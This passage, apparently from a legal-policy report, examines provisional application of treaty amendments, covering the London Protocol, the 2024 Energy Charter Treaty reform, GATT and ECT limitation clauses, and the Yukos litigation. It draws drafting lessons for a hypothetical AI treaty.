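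Meanwhile the technology has changed. Private companies are planning or running many projects to remove carbon dioxide from the sea, often to sell carbon credits. Many of these projects use methods that the 2013 text does not cover, such as making seawater more alkaline or growing biomass. The parties want to add these methods, and according to Dixon they are now debating whether they can amend an amendment that has not yet entered into force. Negotiators of AI rules could easily face the same question if a new training method made a pending amendment obsolete.

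Provisional application would help less with geoengineering than it did with carbon dioxide exports. The states most willing to restrict geoengineering could start at once, but a company that could not get a permit might move its project to a country that had not opted in. States would also be applying early a text that many parties already consider too narrow.

### Does it remove the incentive to ratify?

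A common objection to provisional application is that governments won't bother to ratify an amendment once they have what they want from it. The London Protocol should be a good place to look for this effect, because declaring provisional application gives a state the amendment's practical benefit immediately, while acceptance alone gives it almost nothing until 37 parties have accepted.

Acceptances nevertheless came faster after the resolution. In the ten years before October 2019, six parties accepted the amendment, or 0.6 a year. From then until August 2026, ten more did, or about 1.5 a year. No state has declared provisional application and then taken more than a few weeks to accept the amendment.

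One reason may be that acceptance makes the commitment more credible. A state that has already accepted the amendment can hardly use the exit in Article 25, which is for states that do not intend to become parties. Companies about to invest in pipelines and storage sites for several decades would probably find this reassuring. Preparing both documents together may also be simpler for a government that has to change its national law anyway.

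The figures do not show that the resolution caused the increase. Only Sweden accepted the amendment in the two years after the resolution, and the other nine acceptances came between January 2022 and December 2025. The delay could reflect slow national procedures, or the real cause could be the growth of carbon storage projects, in which case more states would have accepted the amendment without any resolution. The number of parties to the Protocol also rose over the period, so more states were able to accept. With only 16 acceptances in all, the comparison would change noticeably if two or three governments had acted a little earlier or later.

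The geoengineering amendment offers a rough comparison because it belongs to the same treaty and needs the same number of acceptances, but has not been provisionally applied. Twelve years after its adoption, it had nine acceptances. The export amendment had seven at the same age, two years after the resolution. In the year after the 2024 meeting, each amendment gained three acceptances. The export amendment went from twelve, according to Dixon (2024) in *London Convention & London Protocol 2024 Annual Meeting*, to fifteen, and the geoengineering amendment went from six to nine. The two amendments differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but it gives no support to the idea that provisional application slowed acceptances and little to the idea that it sped them up.

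These counts could also miss the most important effect. Before 2019, Norway and the Netherlands could not trade in carbon dioxide until dozens of other governments accepted the amendment, so they had good reason to press them. Now they can trade without those governments. The amendment still needs 21 acceptances, which would take more than nine years even at the pace of 2022 to 2025. Many of the states that have not accepted it have no plans to export or store carbon dioxide, and they will probably not act unless somebody asks them to. Provisional application may have weakened the pressure on the states that were least likely to ratify, even though every state that used it ratified promptly. The size of this effect cannot be determined without knowing how hard Norway and others would have lobbied.

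A restrictive amendment could have the opposite effect on lobbying. States that apply a costly limit early want their competitors bound by it as soon as possible, so they have more reason to press for ratification. But their own companies may urge them not to make the limit permanent until rival countries have joined. The London figures cannot show which pressure would be stronger.

Treaties can also reserve some benefits for states that fully accept an amendment. From 2033, the Kigali Amendment bars its parties from trading HFCs with states that have not joined it. Article V lets a state apply the production and consumption limits provisionally, but doing so does not guarantee exemption from the trade ban. A government that wants to be sure of keeping its market access must therefore ratify.

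## Amendments applied by every party that does not opt out

The London and Kigali amendments apply provisionally only to states that file a declaration. On 3 December 2024 the parties to the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy, chose the opposite default for a large package of amendments. Each party was to apply them from 3 September 2025 unless it filed a refusal within three months or its own law prevented it. Nine of the 40 parties that stayed in the treaty refused in time. Austria and Romania sent notices after the deadline.

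### What the amendments change

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 lets investors from one member country bring arbitration claims against the government of another. Investors had brought 172 such claims by August 2025, according to Tomimatsu, Ishido and colleagues (2025) in *エネルギー憲章条約（ECT）改正条約の暫定的適用*, a Japanese law firm's newsletter. Critics argued that claims over fossil fuels were hindering climate policy. The parties began work on a reform in 2018 and reached an agreement in principle in June 2022. The European Union had pushed for the reform, but then delayed its adoption for two years because its member states disagreed about whether it went far enough, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Completion of the Modernisation of the ECT and the Provisional Application*. The EU eventually gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and let the member states that were still parties decide their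 own votes.

Most of the amendments reduce what governments owe investors. The law firm Steptoe (2025) explains that they define unfair treatment more narrowly and protect ordinary environmental measures from being treated as expropriation. They let tribunals dismiss hopeless claims early. They also prevent investors from one EU country from suing another under the treaty, which had been one of the EU's main aims.

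A government that applies the amendments early is therefore harder to sue. Its own companies lose some protection abroad, which may matter to Japan, since at least four Japanese companies have brought claims under the treaty. But the amendments mainly affect arbitration, and a government can apply most of them without imposing new duties on any company at home, as was also the case with the seabed agreement.

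### Paragraph 1: the annex changes that needed no ratification

Under paragraph 1 of the Energy Charter Conference's *Entry into Force and Provisional Application of Amendments* (2024), the amendments enter into force by the treaty's normal procedure, on the ninetieth day after three quarters of the parties have accepted them. They then apply only between the parties that have accepted them. The parties had reason to expect a long wait, because an earlier amendment, on trade, took about 11 years to enter into force after its adoption in 1998, although most parties applied it provisionally in the meantime.

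Paragraph 1 treats part of Annex NI differently. This annex lists energy materials that fall outside the treaty's investment protection, and the Conference divided the new version into three sections.

- Section A applies to all parties and repeats the materials already on the list, such as fuel wood and charcoal.
- Section B removes protection from certain new investments, made on or after 3 September 2025, in the EU countries that are still parties and in Switzerland. In the EU countries it covers coal, oil and gas, among other things. In Switzerland it covers only some kinds of hydrogen and synthetic fuel.
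- Section C phases out protection for older fossil fuel investments in the EU countries. It ends ten years after Section C takes effect, and by 31 December 2040 at the latest.

Sections A and B entered into force on 3 September 2025 without ratification, because the treaty lets the Conference change this annex by unanimous decision. The Conference could have brought in Section C the same way, but it chose to require ratification, as is required for the amendments themselves. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the parties did so because the annex was being used to limit the range of protected investments, but Section B limits it too, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The more important difference is probably that a company deciding on a new gas plant after September 2025 can take the loss of protection into account, while the owner of an older plant has already spent the money. *The Modernized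 Energy Charter Treaty and Its Provisional Application* (Markert, Doernenburg and Tomimatsu, 2025) also supports immediate application for new investments. Claims that investors submitted before 3 September 2025 continue under the old annex.

A party could not refuse Sections A and B of the annex. Japan opted out of provisional application, but a Japanese company that builds a new gas terminal in Croatia still has no protection under the treaty. In return, Japan has used Section B to deny protection to fossil fuel investors from the EU. If an AI treaty put its training-compute threshold in a similar annex, the parties could lower it on a fixed date without provisional application, but every voting party would have to agree.

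### Paragraphs 2 to 4: in by default

Paragraph 2 covers everything else in the package. Each party "agrees to apply" the amendments, Section C and the other annex changes from 3 September 2025, to the extent that this is "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". As under the Arms Trade Treaty, provisional application ends for each party when the amendments enter into force for it.

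The 1994 seabed agreement applied provisionally only to states that had taken some step, such as supporting its adoption. Paragraph 2 covers every party, whether or not it voted. The Conference adopted the package unanimously, so the arrangement has a sound basis in the consent of the states that voted. However, the treaty requires unanimity only among the parties present and voting. A party that sent nobody to the meeting could argue that it never consented, much as Dire Tladi argued in the International Law Commission about states that stay silent.

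Under paragraph 3, a party could refuse, without giving a reason, by declaring to the depositary before 3 March 2025 that it was "not able to accept" provisional application. Until the party withdraws its refusal or the amendments enter into force for it, the amendments do not affect the state or its investors, and neither can claim their benefits. Excluding investors from the benefits matters because most of the treaty's users are companies. Investors from a refusing state might otherwise have tried to claim the amended treaty's new protection for hydrogen and carbon capture projects.

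A state could refuse provisional application only in the first three months, but it can withdraw its refusal at any time. After those three months, a state that wants to stop applying the amendments provisionally has to use paragraph 4. It notifies the depositary that it does not intend to ratify them, and its provisional application ends after 60 days. This is stricter than the ILC Guide, whose default rules also let a state stop on other grounds while still hoping to ratify.

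Paragraph 4 also leaves a gap in how the ten-year countdown in Section C works. IISD's *Several States Not Provisionally applying ECT Reform* (2025) points out that the countdown starts with provisional application. If a state ends provisional application after four years and ratifies after six, the decision does not settle whether the countdown has run the whole time.

The amendments name the treaty's Secretariat to replace Portugal as depositary, because Portugal was leaving. This change could not be left to provisional application, since the treaty would be hard to run with two depositaries, even though two standards of investment protection can apply at once. An official EU text reproduced by EU Monitor explains that the parties were not all expected to apply the amendments provisionally, so they proposed a separate decision making the Secretariat interim depositary from 2 February 2025.

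### Who refused, and why

Law firms give different totals for the refusals. Steptoe lists ten among the 40 remaining parties: Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania and Switzerland. Markert and colleagues report eleven, leaving out Austria and adding the Netherlands and the United Kingdom (for Gibraltar).

The depositary's notices support a count of nine. Tomimatsu and colleagues checked the depositary's website on 1 August 2025 and found the same parties as on Steptoe's list, except that Austria was missing and the Netherlands was included. The Dutch entry should not count, because the Netherlands left the treaty in June 2025 and confirmed that its letter had no legal implications, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Communication from the Kingdom of the Netherlands*. The United Kingdom had also left before provisional application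 began. Austria did not write to the depositary until 27 August 2025, and the Secretariat recorded its letter under paragraph 2, which concerns national law, rather than as a refusal under paragraph 3.

One of the nine refusals, Japan's, may have been late. The decision required delivery before 3 March 2025, and Markert and colleagues date Japan's declaration to that day. The Secretariat still published it as a valid refusal.

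It is even harder to establish which parties are taking part. Steptoe names 30 that should have started applying the amendments in September 2025, while Markert and colleagues, writing in the same month, name only 19. Greece, Ireland and Sweden are among those on the first list but not the second. Steptoe's list follows more closely from the decision, under which a party that does nothing applies the amendments. But only the states that opt out produce documents, so an investor who wants to prove that Mongolia applies the amendments has no Mongolian declaration to cite.

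Few of the published reasons for opting out are longer than a sentence. The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Declaration by the Principality of Liechtenstein under Paragraph 3(a)* (2025) only repeats the decision's wording. Estonia gave more detail, saying that it would begin provisional application once it had completed its national procedures and expressly notified its agreement, which turned the opt-out into an opt-in for Estonia. The Netherlands said it was already leaving the treaty.

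The Swiss government had called the amended treaty "of great interest to Switzerland", according to *Federal Council wants to modernize controversial energy agreement* in The Swiss Times. But it planned a public consultation for the following spring and left approval to parliament. Switzerland could hardly have completed either step before 3 March, which may explain its refusal, though other motives are possible. Markert and colleagues mention conflicting priorities and regulatory uncertainty as well as domestic legal constraints.

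IISD notes that the refusing states had negotiated the reform for years and voted for it. Their refusals are therefore weak evidence of opposition to the amendments. A government that needs parliament's approval cannot usually get it in three months, and if it is unsure what its law allows, the safe course is to refuse. A longer period might have reduced the number of refusals. It need not have delayed provisional application, which did not begin until six months after the deadline.

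### Romania's late notice

Romania filed no refusal by March, and both law firms listed it among the states applying the amendments. On 16 September 2025, thirteen days after provisional application had begun, Romania wrote to the depositary. Steptoe updated its article to report that Romania would not apply the amendments provisionally because this would be inconsistent with its national legislation. The Energy Charter Secretariat published the notice as *Communication from Romania in relation to Paragraph 2* (2025), the same label it had used for Austria's letter.

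Under the wording of the decision, Romania had no duty to apply the package on 3 September or any later day if Romanian law prevents the government from applying an amendment before parliament has approved it. The limit in paragraph 2 is part of the duty itself. It has no deadline, and a state does not have to announce that it is relying on it. In that case, Romania's letter informed the other parties of the legal position but did not change it.

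Under this reading, the March deadline still matters, even though a state could get the same result in September. A state that refused by the deadline under paragraph 3 did not need a conflict with its national law, and nobody could question its decision. This is true even though paragraph 3 describes a refusing state as "not able" to accept provisional application, which sounds like the legal obstacle that paragraph 2 covers. Romania does need such a conflict, because it relies on paragraph 2. Another party or an arbitral tribunal could examine Romanian law and conclude that it permits provisional application, in which case Romania has been bound since 3 September 2025.

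Romania's position may also be only partly right. Paragraph 2 limits the duty only "to the extent" of the inconsistency, so a statute that conflicted with one amendment might excuse Romania from that amendment alone, while a general rule against applying unratified treaties would more plausibly cover them all. Article 45 of the original treaty contains very similar words, whose meaning was disputed in the litigation over the Russian oil company Yukos.

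Paragraph 4 offered Romania a safer way to end provisional application. If Romania had given notice on 16 September that it did not intend to ratify, its provisional application would have ended by mid-November regardless of its national law. In that case, it would have been bound for about ten weeks and would have had to rule out ratification publicly.

The choice of paragraph also affects companies. The rule that puts a refusing state's investors back under the old text applies only if the state refused under paragraph 3. If a Romanian company brought a claim against Türkiye, Türkiye could therefore argue that it still applies the amendments to Romanian investors, even though Romania does not apply them to Turkish ones. The better view is that the old text governs in both directions, because an amendment can operate between two states only if both apply it. The Conference could have avoided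 the argument by extending the rule to states that rely on paragraph 2 and requiring them to say so before 3 September.

### Which text protects which investor

Steptoe describes the treaty as running at three speeds: one for states that apply the amendments, one for those that refused them, and one for those that left the treaty. The late notices and Denmark's departure add two more positions.

| Position in September 2025 | Members | Treaty text |
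|---|---|---|
| Applying the amendments provisionally | 29 parties, including Sweden, Türkiye and Ukraine | Amended text among themselves; old text, with the new Sections A and B, towards parties that stayed out |
| Refused by the deadline | Belgium, Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Switzerland | Old text, with the new Sections A and B |
| Sent a notice under paragraph 2 | Austria, Romania | Probably the same as for the states that refused |
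| Had left before 3 September | The EU, Euratom and ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom | Probably the old text, for 20 years, for investments made before they left |
| Left on 4 September | Denmark | Unclear |

Two neighbouring sites could have different legal protection because of where their owners are based. Suppose a company built a gas storage site in Croatia in 2020. If the company is Turkish, the site loses its protection on 3 September 2035, because both countries apply Section C provisionally. If it is Japanese, the countdown to losing protection has not started, and the site stays protected at least until the amendments enter into force between Japan and Croatia. The Japanese owner can also still rely on the old, broader definition of unfair treatment.

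Tribunals may not apply the amendments exactly as the states intended. Wolters Kluwer expects that some arbitrators could hesitate to let investors lose rights before the amendments have formally entered into force. But it also suggests that tribunals could treat the Conference's unanimous approval as an agreement on what the old text means, at least for amendments presented as clarifications, such as the ban on claims between EU countries, which begins with the words "For greater certainty". That argument could give some of the amendments effect even for states that refused them. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 3, under which the amendments are not to affect a refusing state or its investors.

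The treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Tomimatsu and colleagues ask whether the old or the amended text governs this protection for members that left between December 2024, when the amendments were adopted, and September 2025. These members include the EU, the United Kingdom and Spain. They point out that the Netherlands would have had little reason to refuse provisional application unless it thought the amendments might otherwise apply to it. The later confirmation that the Dutch letter had no legal implications weakens that inference. The old text is also the more natural answer, since none of these members applied the amendments while they belonged to the treaty, except Denmark, which did so for one day.

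EconoTimes' *ExxonMobil Affiliates Challenge EU Carbon-Storage Rule Under Energy Charter Treaty* (November 2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes a challenge by ExxonMobil affiliates to an EU rule that requires 44 producers to help reach a carbon-storage goal of 50 million tonnes a year. The EU left the treaty on 28 June 2025, so investments made before then should keep their protection until 2045. If the unamended text governs, the EU has to defend its climate rule without the amendments it spent years negotiating for such cases.

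### Two ratifications and seven withdrawals

By late October 2026 the depositary had announced two ratifications of the amendments, by Slovakia in March 2026 and Croatia in September. By then seven parties had given notice that they were leaving the treaty, Lithuania in August 2025 and Iceland, Ireland, Romania, Bulgaria, Moldova and Sweden in 2026. Each withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so only Lithuania had left.

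Iceland wanted its treaty obligations to match its climate goals, according to IISD's *Climate Commitments Drive Iceland’s Exit from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). The letter from Romania's foreign minister, Oana-Silvia Toiu (2026), gives no reasons. There is little sign that provisional application itself drove governments away or made them slow to ratify. Many European governments had begun leaving before the amendments were adopted, and none of the nine states that refused provisional application has ratified either.

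With 39 parties left after Lithuania's departure, the amendments need 30 ratifications to enter into force, and 29 parties are applying them provisionally. Once the other six withdrawing parties have left, 33 will remain, 24 of them applying the amendments provisionally. If the threshold follows current membership, it will then be 25. In both cases, ratification by every party applying the amendments provisionally would fall one short of the threshold.

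The question that Denmark raised also applies to Iceland, Ireland, Bulgaria, Moldova and Sweden, which will all have applied the amendments for more than a year when they leave. A tribunal might hold that their existing investors remain covered by the treaty as it applied on the last day of membership, including the amendments. It might instead hold that a state applies amendments provisionally only while it is a party, so the old text applies again for 20 years after the state leaves. Neither paragraph 2 nor paragraph 4 rules out this second result, which would be perverse because a government that left for the sake of its climate policy would be more exposed to claims than one that stayed.

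EU countries have dealt with part of the problem among themselves. The European Union's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) provides that investors cannot use the treaty for claims between EU countries, and that the 20-year protection has no effect between them. The Dutch government's treaty site, Overheid.nl (2026), shows that the EU and every member state except Hungary signed the agreement on 18 February 2026. It entered into force on 25 June, thirty days after Germany became the second state to ratify it, following Sweden. Eight of the signatories, including Belgium and Finland, still belonged to the Energy Charter Treaty but were not applying the amendment that would have barred the same claims. The separate agreement took four months to enter into force because it did not need three quarters of the parties to ratify it, but it binds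 only the states that do, and four had ratified it by September 2026.

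## Clauses that limit provisional application to what national law permits

Romania's 2025 notice relied on a national-law limitation clause, which requires provisional application only as far as a state's own law allows. The 1994 seabed agreement also contains one. Under such a clause, a state does not breach the treaty by withholding provisional application that its law prohibits. Without the clause, the conflict with national law would be no defence, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify breaking a treaty.

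Governments insist on these clauses because they often agree to provisional application before their parliaments have voted. Without one, a government could take on an international duty to do something that a national statute forbids. The clause also stops a government from using an unratified treaty to override its parliament's laws. Under Guideline 12 of the ILC Guide, states may agree on such limits.

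Negotiators accept limitation clauses because they bring in more states. But the clauses can leave the other parties unsure how much of the treaty a state is applying. In the litigation over the Russian oil company Yukos, the two sides argued for years over what one such clause meant, with more than $50 billion at stake.

### The GATT exception for existing legislation

Governments tested an earlier limitation clause many times under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Eight of them, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, undertook in a protocol of 30 October 1947 to apply the agreement provisionally from the start of 1948. Under the protocol, reprinted in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, governments had to apply Parts I and III in full, including the tariff cuts they had promised each other. They had to apply Part II, which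 contains the rules on import restrictions, internal taxes and subsidies, only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation".

The negotiators wanted the tariff cuts to start quickly, and several delegations had warned that full entry into force could take a long time. They also expected the charter of a new International Trade Organization to replace Part II soon, so having parliaments rewrite their laws first made little sense. The charter never entered into force, and the exception stayed in use until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the old system in the mid-1990s.

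The member governments soon narrowed the exception. In 1949 their chairman ruled that "existing" meant in force on 30 October 1947, even for governments that had signed later. The same year they agreed that a law counted only if it was mandatory, meaning it "imposes on the executive authority requirements which cannot be modified by executive action". A 1945 Brazilian law that taxed imports and Brazilian goods at different rates met this test because only Brazil's Congress could change the rates.

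Norway failed the test in 1989. It restricted imports of apples and pears for part of the year and argued that decisions its parliament had made before the protocol required this. The panel that heard the dispute required Norway to show legislation in the formal sense that predated the protocol and was mandatory. Norway's main law, from 1934, was old enough, but it provided only that the king "can decide" to prohibit imports. This allowed the government to restrict fruit imports but did not require it to, and the government had not used the law for apples and pears before 1958. Norway also cited a political programme of 1945 and a white paper that its parliament had endorsed in 1947, but the panel found that these were policy guidelines and did not mention import restrictions on fruit. The panel also thought it unjustified to extend the exception beyond its original purpose after four decades.

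The Norwegian test would also be demanding for AI rules. If a country's law allowed a minister to order safety tests but did not require it, the minister would have to order them, because doing so would not conflict with the law.

The exception also did not let a country reverse changes that had brought its law closer to the GATT rules. American copyright law had long restricted imports of certain English-language books by American authors printed abroad. In 1976 Congress set the restriction to expire on 1 July 1982, but in July 1982 it postponed the expiry. According to the WTO's *United States Manufacturing Clause*, a panel found in 1984 that setting the expiry date had been a step towards the GATT rules, and that the United States could not reverse it even though the restriction was no worse than it had been in 1947.

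A later panel confirmed in 1992 that a state relying on the exception had to prove that it applied. Governments dropped the exception when they carried the agreement over into the WTO. The *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* (1994) excludes the 1947 protocol and the matching exceptions in the terms on which later members had joined.

### Article 45 of the Energy Charter Treaty

The exception in Article 45, paragraph 1, of the Energy Charter Treaty is broader than the GATT exception. Each signatory has to apply the treaty provisionally only "to the extent that such provisional application is not inconsistent" with its national law, which covers regulations and ordinary laws as well as the constitution. The paragraph does not set a date by which those laws must have existed or identify any part of the treaty that states must apply regardless of national law.

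Under paragraph 2, a state could also declare when signing that it was "not able to accept" provisional application. Neither that state nor its investors could then claim its benefits. Twelve of the 49 signatories made this declaration, among them Japan, Norway and Switzerland. Six others, including Austria, Italy and Romania, relied on paragraph 1 instead. Russia signed on 17 December 1994 without doing either.

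Two readings of paragraph 1 emerged. On the whole-treaty reading, a tribunal asks only whether the state's law allows provisional application as such. If it does, the state must apply every article. On the provision-by-provision reading, the tribunal compares each article with national law, and the state must apply only the articles that do not conflict with it.

### Kardassopoulos v. Georgia

In the first of these cases, Ioannis Kardassopoulos, a Greek investor, claimed that Georgia had expropriated his investment there. The disputed measures dated from 1995 to 1997, but the treaty did not enter into force until 16 April 1998. His claim under the treaty therefore depended on whether Georgia and Greece had been applying it provisionally. Georgia argued that neither country's law allowed this.

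The tribunal ruled against Georgia in July 2007, in a decision published by ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. It reasoned that the states had agreed to apply "this Treaty", meaning all of it, as if it were already in force. It accepted that a state could rely on paragraph 1 without making a declaration under paragraph 2, but held that Georgia had to prove the conflict with national law because it was invoking an exception.

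Georgia could not show that its law barred provisional application. Its best evidence was a 1997 law which provided that Georgia would apply a provisionally applicable treaty from the moment the treaty entered into force, even though provisional application means applying a treaty before then. That law was not retroactive, and Georgia's earlier laws did not mention provisional application. The Greek constitution makes treaties part of national law once parliament has ratified them, but the tribunal did not think this implied a ban on applying them earlier. It found that both states had applied the treaty from the day they signed it.

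The decision is often read as support for the whole-treaty reading, and its language leans toward that reading. However, Georgia had argued that provisional application was impossible altogether, so the arbitrators did not have to decide what would happen if a state's law allowed provisional application but conflicted with a single article.

### The Yukos awards

That problem arose in the Yukos cases. From 2003 the Russian tax authorities made very large claims against Yukos, then sold its assets to enforce them, and the company went bankrupt in August 2006. Three companies that had together held most of its shares brought arbitration claims under Article 26 of the treaty. Russia replied that under its law only Russian courts could hear disputes over taxation and expropriation, unless parliament agreed otherwise. Parliament had never ratified the treaty, so Russia argued that Article 26 had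 never applied.

The shareholders argued that Russia should at least have warned the other signatories. The tribunal rejected this argument in its interim award of 30 November 2009, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Paragraph 2 provides that a state "may" make a declaration, and paragraph 1 does not mention notice. The arbitrators accepted that many negotiators had wanted states to be open about their legal obstacles, but the final text did not require it. Russia could therefore raise the limitation for the first time in the arbitration, after years of supporting provisional application.

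The tribunal rejected Russia's reading of the limitation, concentrating on the word "such". In its view, "such provisional application" referred back to the provisional application of "this Treaty", and so to the treaty as a whole, which made paragraph 1 an "all-or-nothing" proposition. The tribunal added that all six states that had relied on the paragraph had used it to avoid the entire treaty, not particular articles. It also feared that Russia's reading would let a state make shifting claims about its own law after a dispute had begun.

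The tribunal's argument from the wording is not convincing. "To the extent that" normally introduces a matter of degree, but the tribunal read it almost as if it were "if". Russia also pointed out that a mere regulation could hardly rule out provisional application in principle, so the word "regulations" would have little purpose if the treaty had to apply provisionally either in full or not at all. The tribunal considered only two possibilities, that states had agreed to apply the entire treaty or some parts of it. But a state can also agree to apply a whole treaty except where it conflicts with national law.

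The tribunal's reliance on Article 27 of the Vienna Convention has a similar weakness. That article prevents a state from using national law to excuse breaking a duty, but the dispute was about how far the duty went. The concern about shifting claims is more persuasive, though much of the problem came from the tribunal's own conclusion that no notice was necessary. The arbitrators accepted that states could agree to test each provision separately if they used clear enough language.

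Once the tribunal had chosen the whole-treaty reading, it easily found that Russian law allowed provisional application. Russia's own statute on treaties provided for it, and an expert for the shareholders counted some 45 treaties that Russia was then applying provisionally. The tribunal also held that the relevant law was the law at the time of signature, since a state could otherwise escape its promise by legislating later. But the statute, the tribunal's main evidence, dates from 1995, and Russia signed in December 1994. The result would probably have been the same without the statute, because the Soviet Union had also applied treaties provisionally, and the Russian government later told parliament that the treaty's provisions on provisional application had been in line with Russian law when Russia signed.

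The tribunal added that the shareholders would have succeeded even on Russia's reading. It found that Russia's 1991 and 1999 foreign investment laws allowed arbitration of disputes between investors and the state, so Article 26 did not conflict with them.

On 18 July 2014 the tribunal issued three nearly identical final awards. It found that Russia had breached the treaty's article on expropriation and ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion in total (UK Supreme Court, 2025).

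### The Dutch court rulings

The arbitration had its legal seat in The Hague, so Russia could ask the Dutch courts to set the awards aside. The Hague District Court's *Judgment of 20 April 2016* set them aside after examining much the same material as the tribunal, including the two investment laws and the statute on treaties. The judges applied Article 45 to each treaty provision separately. They concluded that Russian law gave no basis for sending disputes about the state's public powers, such as taxation, to international arbitration without parliament's approval, and that Russia had therefore never validly agreed to arbitrate.

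The Hague Court of Appeal reinstated the awards in February 2020. Its reading lay between the other two. It held that a conflict counted only if national law ruled out provisional application itself, either for treaties in general or for particular kinds of treaty provision. An ordinary conflict between Article 26 and Russian rules on the jurisdiction of courts was therefore not enough. The judges found no Russian rule that excluded the provisional application of an arbitration clause.

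This reading is the most convincing of the three. It gives "to the extent" some meaning, since a state can be free of one part of a treaty and still have to apply the rest. It also limits which national laws a state can invoke later, because relatively few deal with provisional application. But it gives the word "regulations" little effect, and a government that signed believing the clause protected all its existing statutes would get much less protection than it expected.

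In November 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Russia's objections about the treaty's interpretation, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. It sent one issue, an allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration, to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which rejected the allegation in February 2024. The Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025. OSK's *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (2025) notes that the final ruling did not reopen questions of law. OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025) puts the debt at more than $65 billion with interest.

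The Dutch rulings also matter outside the Netherlands. The English Court of Appeal accepted in 2025 that a foreign court's decision could prevent Russia from arguing again that it was immune from the claim. By March 2026 the shareholders were seeking to enforce the awards in England (High Court of England and Wales, *Hulley v Russia*, 2026). But the Dutch courts decided only how one clause affected one set of awards, and an arbitral tribunal under another treaty could read similar words differently. The parties to the Energy Charter Treaty could have settled the matter in their 2024 decision on the amendments, but they reused almost the same wording without explaining it.

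### One clause under three readings

Suppose an amendment to an AI treaty requires each state to test models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and to send the results to the other parties. The amendment provides: "Each party shall apply this amendment provisionally to the extent that such application is not inconsistent with its laws."

State A's law allows the government to apply treaties provisionally. State A also has a trade-secrets statute that forbids officials to send confidential company data abroad. State B has the same statute, but its law on treaties also prohibits the provisional application of any provision that conflicts with a statute. State C's constitution does not allow provisional application at all.

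| State | Whole-treaty reading | Court of Appeal's reading | Provision-by-provision reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Must test and send results | Must test and send results | Must test only |
| B | Probably must test and send results | Must test only | Must test only |
| C | No duty | No duty | No duty |

State A is in the hardest position. Under the whole-treaty reading, its officials break national law if they send the results, and the state breaks international law if they don't. The Court of Appeal's reading leads to the same outcome, because the trade-secrets statute does not deal with provisional application. Only the provision-by-provision reading removes the conflict, but then State A may receive other countries' test results without having to send its own.

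Having no relevant national law could cause more trouble than having one that conflicts with the treaty. Suppose State A has no statute that lets the government order a company to test its models. The District Court treated the lack of a legal basis for arbitration in Russian law as an inconsistency. Under that approach, State A might not have to require tests. The arbitrators in *Kardassopoulos* refused to infer a prohibition from silence, but the laws they considered dealt with treaties, not the subject the treaty regulated. Many countries may have no suitable testing law when an amendment is adopted, so the clause should state whether a lack of legal power counts as an inconsistency with national law.

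### Drafting a clearer clause

Negotiators can remove much of the doubt by stating which reading they intend. They can adopt the whole-treaty reading by exempting a state only if its law prohibits provisional application as such. They can protect individual statutes by referring to "any provision of this amendment" that conflicts with national law. The Yukos tribunal would have accepted this second version, since it objected to the lack of clear wording, not to the arrangement itself.

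The parties can also require each state to list, by a deadline, its conflicting laws and the provisions they affect. Voluntary lists have not worked well. When the GATT members asked each other for such lists in the 1950s, only 13 governments replied. The panel in the Norwegian case counted six that named laws and seven that said they had none, though the WTO elsewhere puts the number with such laws at seven. The governments understood that the lists were incomplete and did not bind them. Norway had sent no list, which the panel noted but could not treat as a breach of duty.

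The Energy Charter Treaty's secretariat kept a list of signatories that did not intend to apply the treaty provisionally. The first version, from two days after the signing, left out Luxembourg, whose government had relied on paragraph 1 without sending a declaration.

A list therefore needs a consequence for omissions, and the simplest is that a state cannot rely on a law it has not listed by the deadline. The Energy Charter Treaty used a list in this way for a different purpose. States moving to a market economy could temporarily suspend certain duties, but only if an annex named the state. The annex named Russia for two provisions, so investors and other governments could look up what Russia had asked for.

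A strict deadline also has drawbacks. A government with little time may list every law that might conflict, or refuse provisional application altogether, as some Energy Charter parties may have done when they had three months to decide. A federal state may not know about every conflicting law in its provinces. The parties can reduce these problems by allowing several months, asking states to list only laws that leave the government no discretion, and letting a state add a law later if the others agree.

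The clause should also set a date by which a national law must exist to count. Otherwise, a state could pass a new secrecy law after the amendment's adoption and exempt itself from a duty it had already accepted. The date of adoption is a suitable cutoff because many amendments are not signed. The parties can add the rule from the American copyright case, so that a state that repeals a listed law cannot bring it back during provisional application. Placing the burden of proof on the state that relies on the exception, as the GATT panel and the *Kardassopoulos* tribunal both did, is sensible because that state knows its own law best.

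The clause also needs a separate sentence on reciprocity. Article 45, like the 2024 decision, does not expressly withhold the benefits of provisional application from a state that relies on the limitation. In the AI example, the parties could agree that a state listing its trade-secrets statute has no right to receive the others' test results until it can send its own.

Negotiators can keep the most important duties outside the limitation clause, as the GATT governments did with their tariff cuts. An AI amendment could require every participating state to carry out the tests and allow exceptions only for sharing the results. Some governments would stay out because they could not promise the tests without new legislation, but those that joined would know that every participating state had promised to test.

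## What national constitutions allow governments to do

A national-law limitation clause can exclude more of a treaty for one country than for another, because the laws of the countries that rely on it differ widely. Belarus has applied treaties provisionally more than 200 times, while Brazil's government has no power to apply them provisionally. The governments of Germany and Canada can agree to provisional application only if national law already lets them meet the obligations they would take on.

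### When a state can rely on its own law

Guideline 10 of the International Law Commission's Guide extends the rule in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention to provisional application, so a state cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to perform. The Commission explains that this covers internal law of every kind, not only rules on provisional application. If a government agrees to apply a new testing requirement at once, then finds that no statute lets it order companies to run the tests, the state is in breach.

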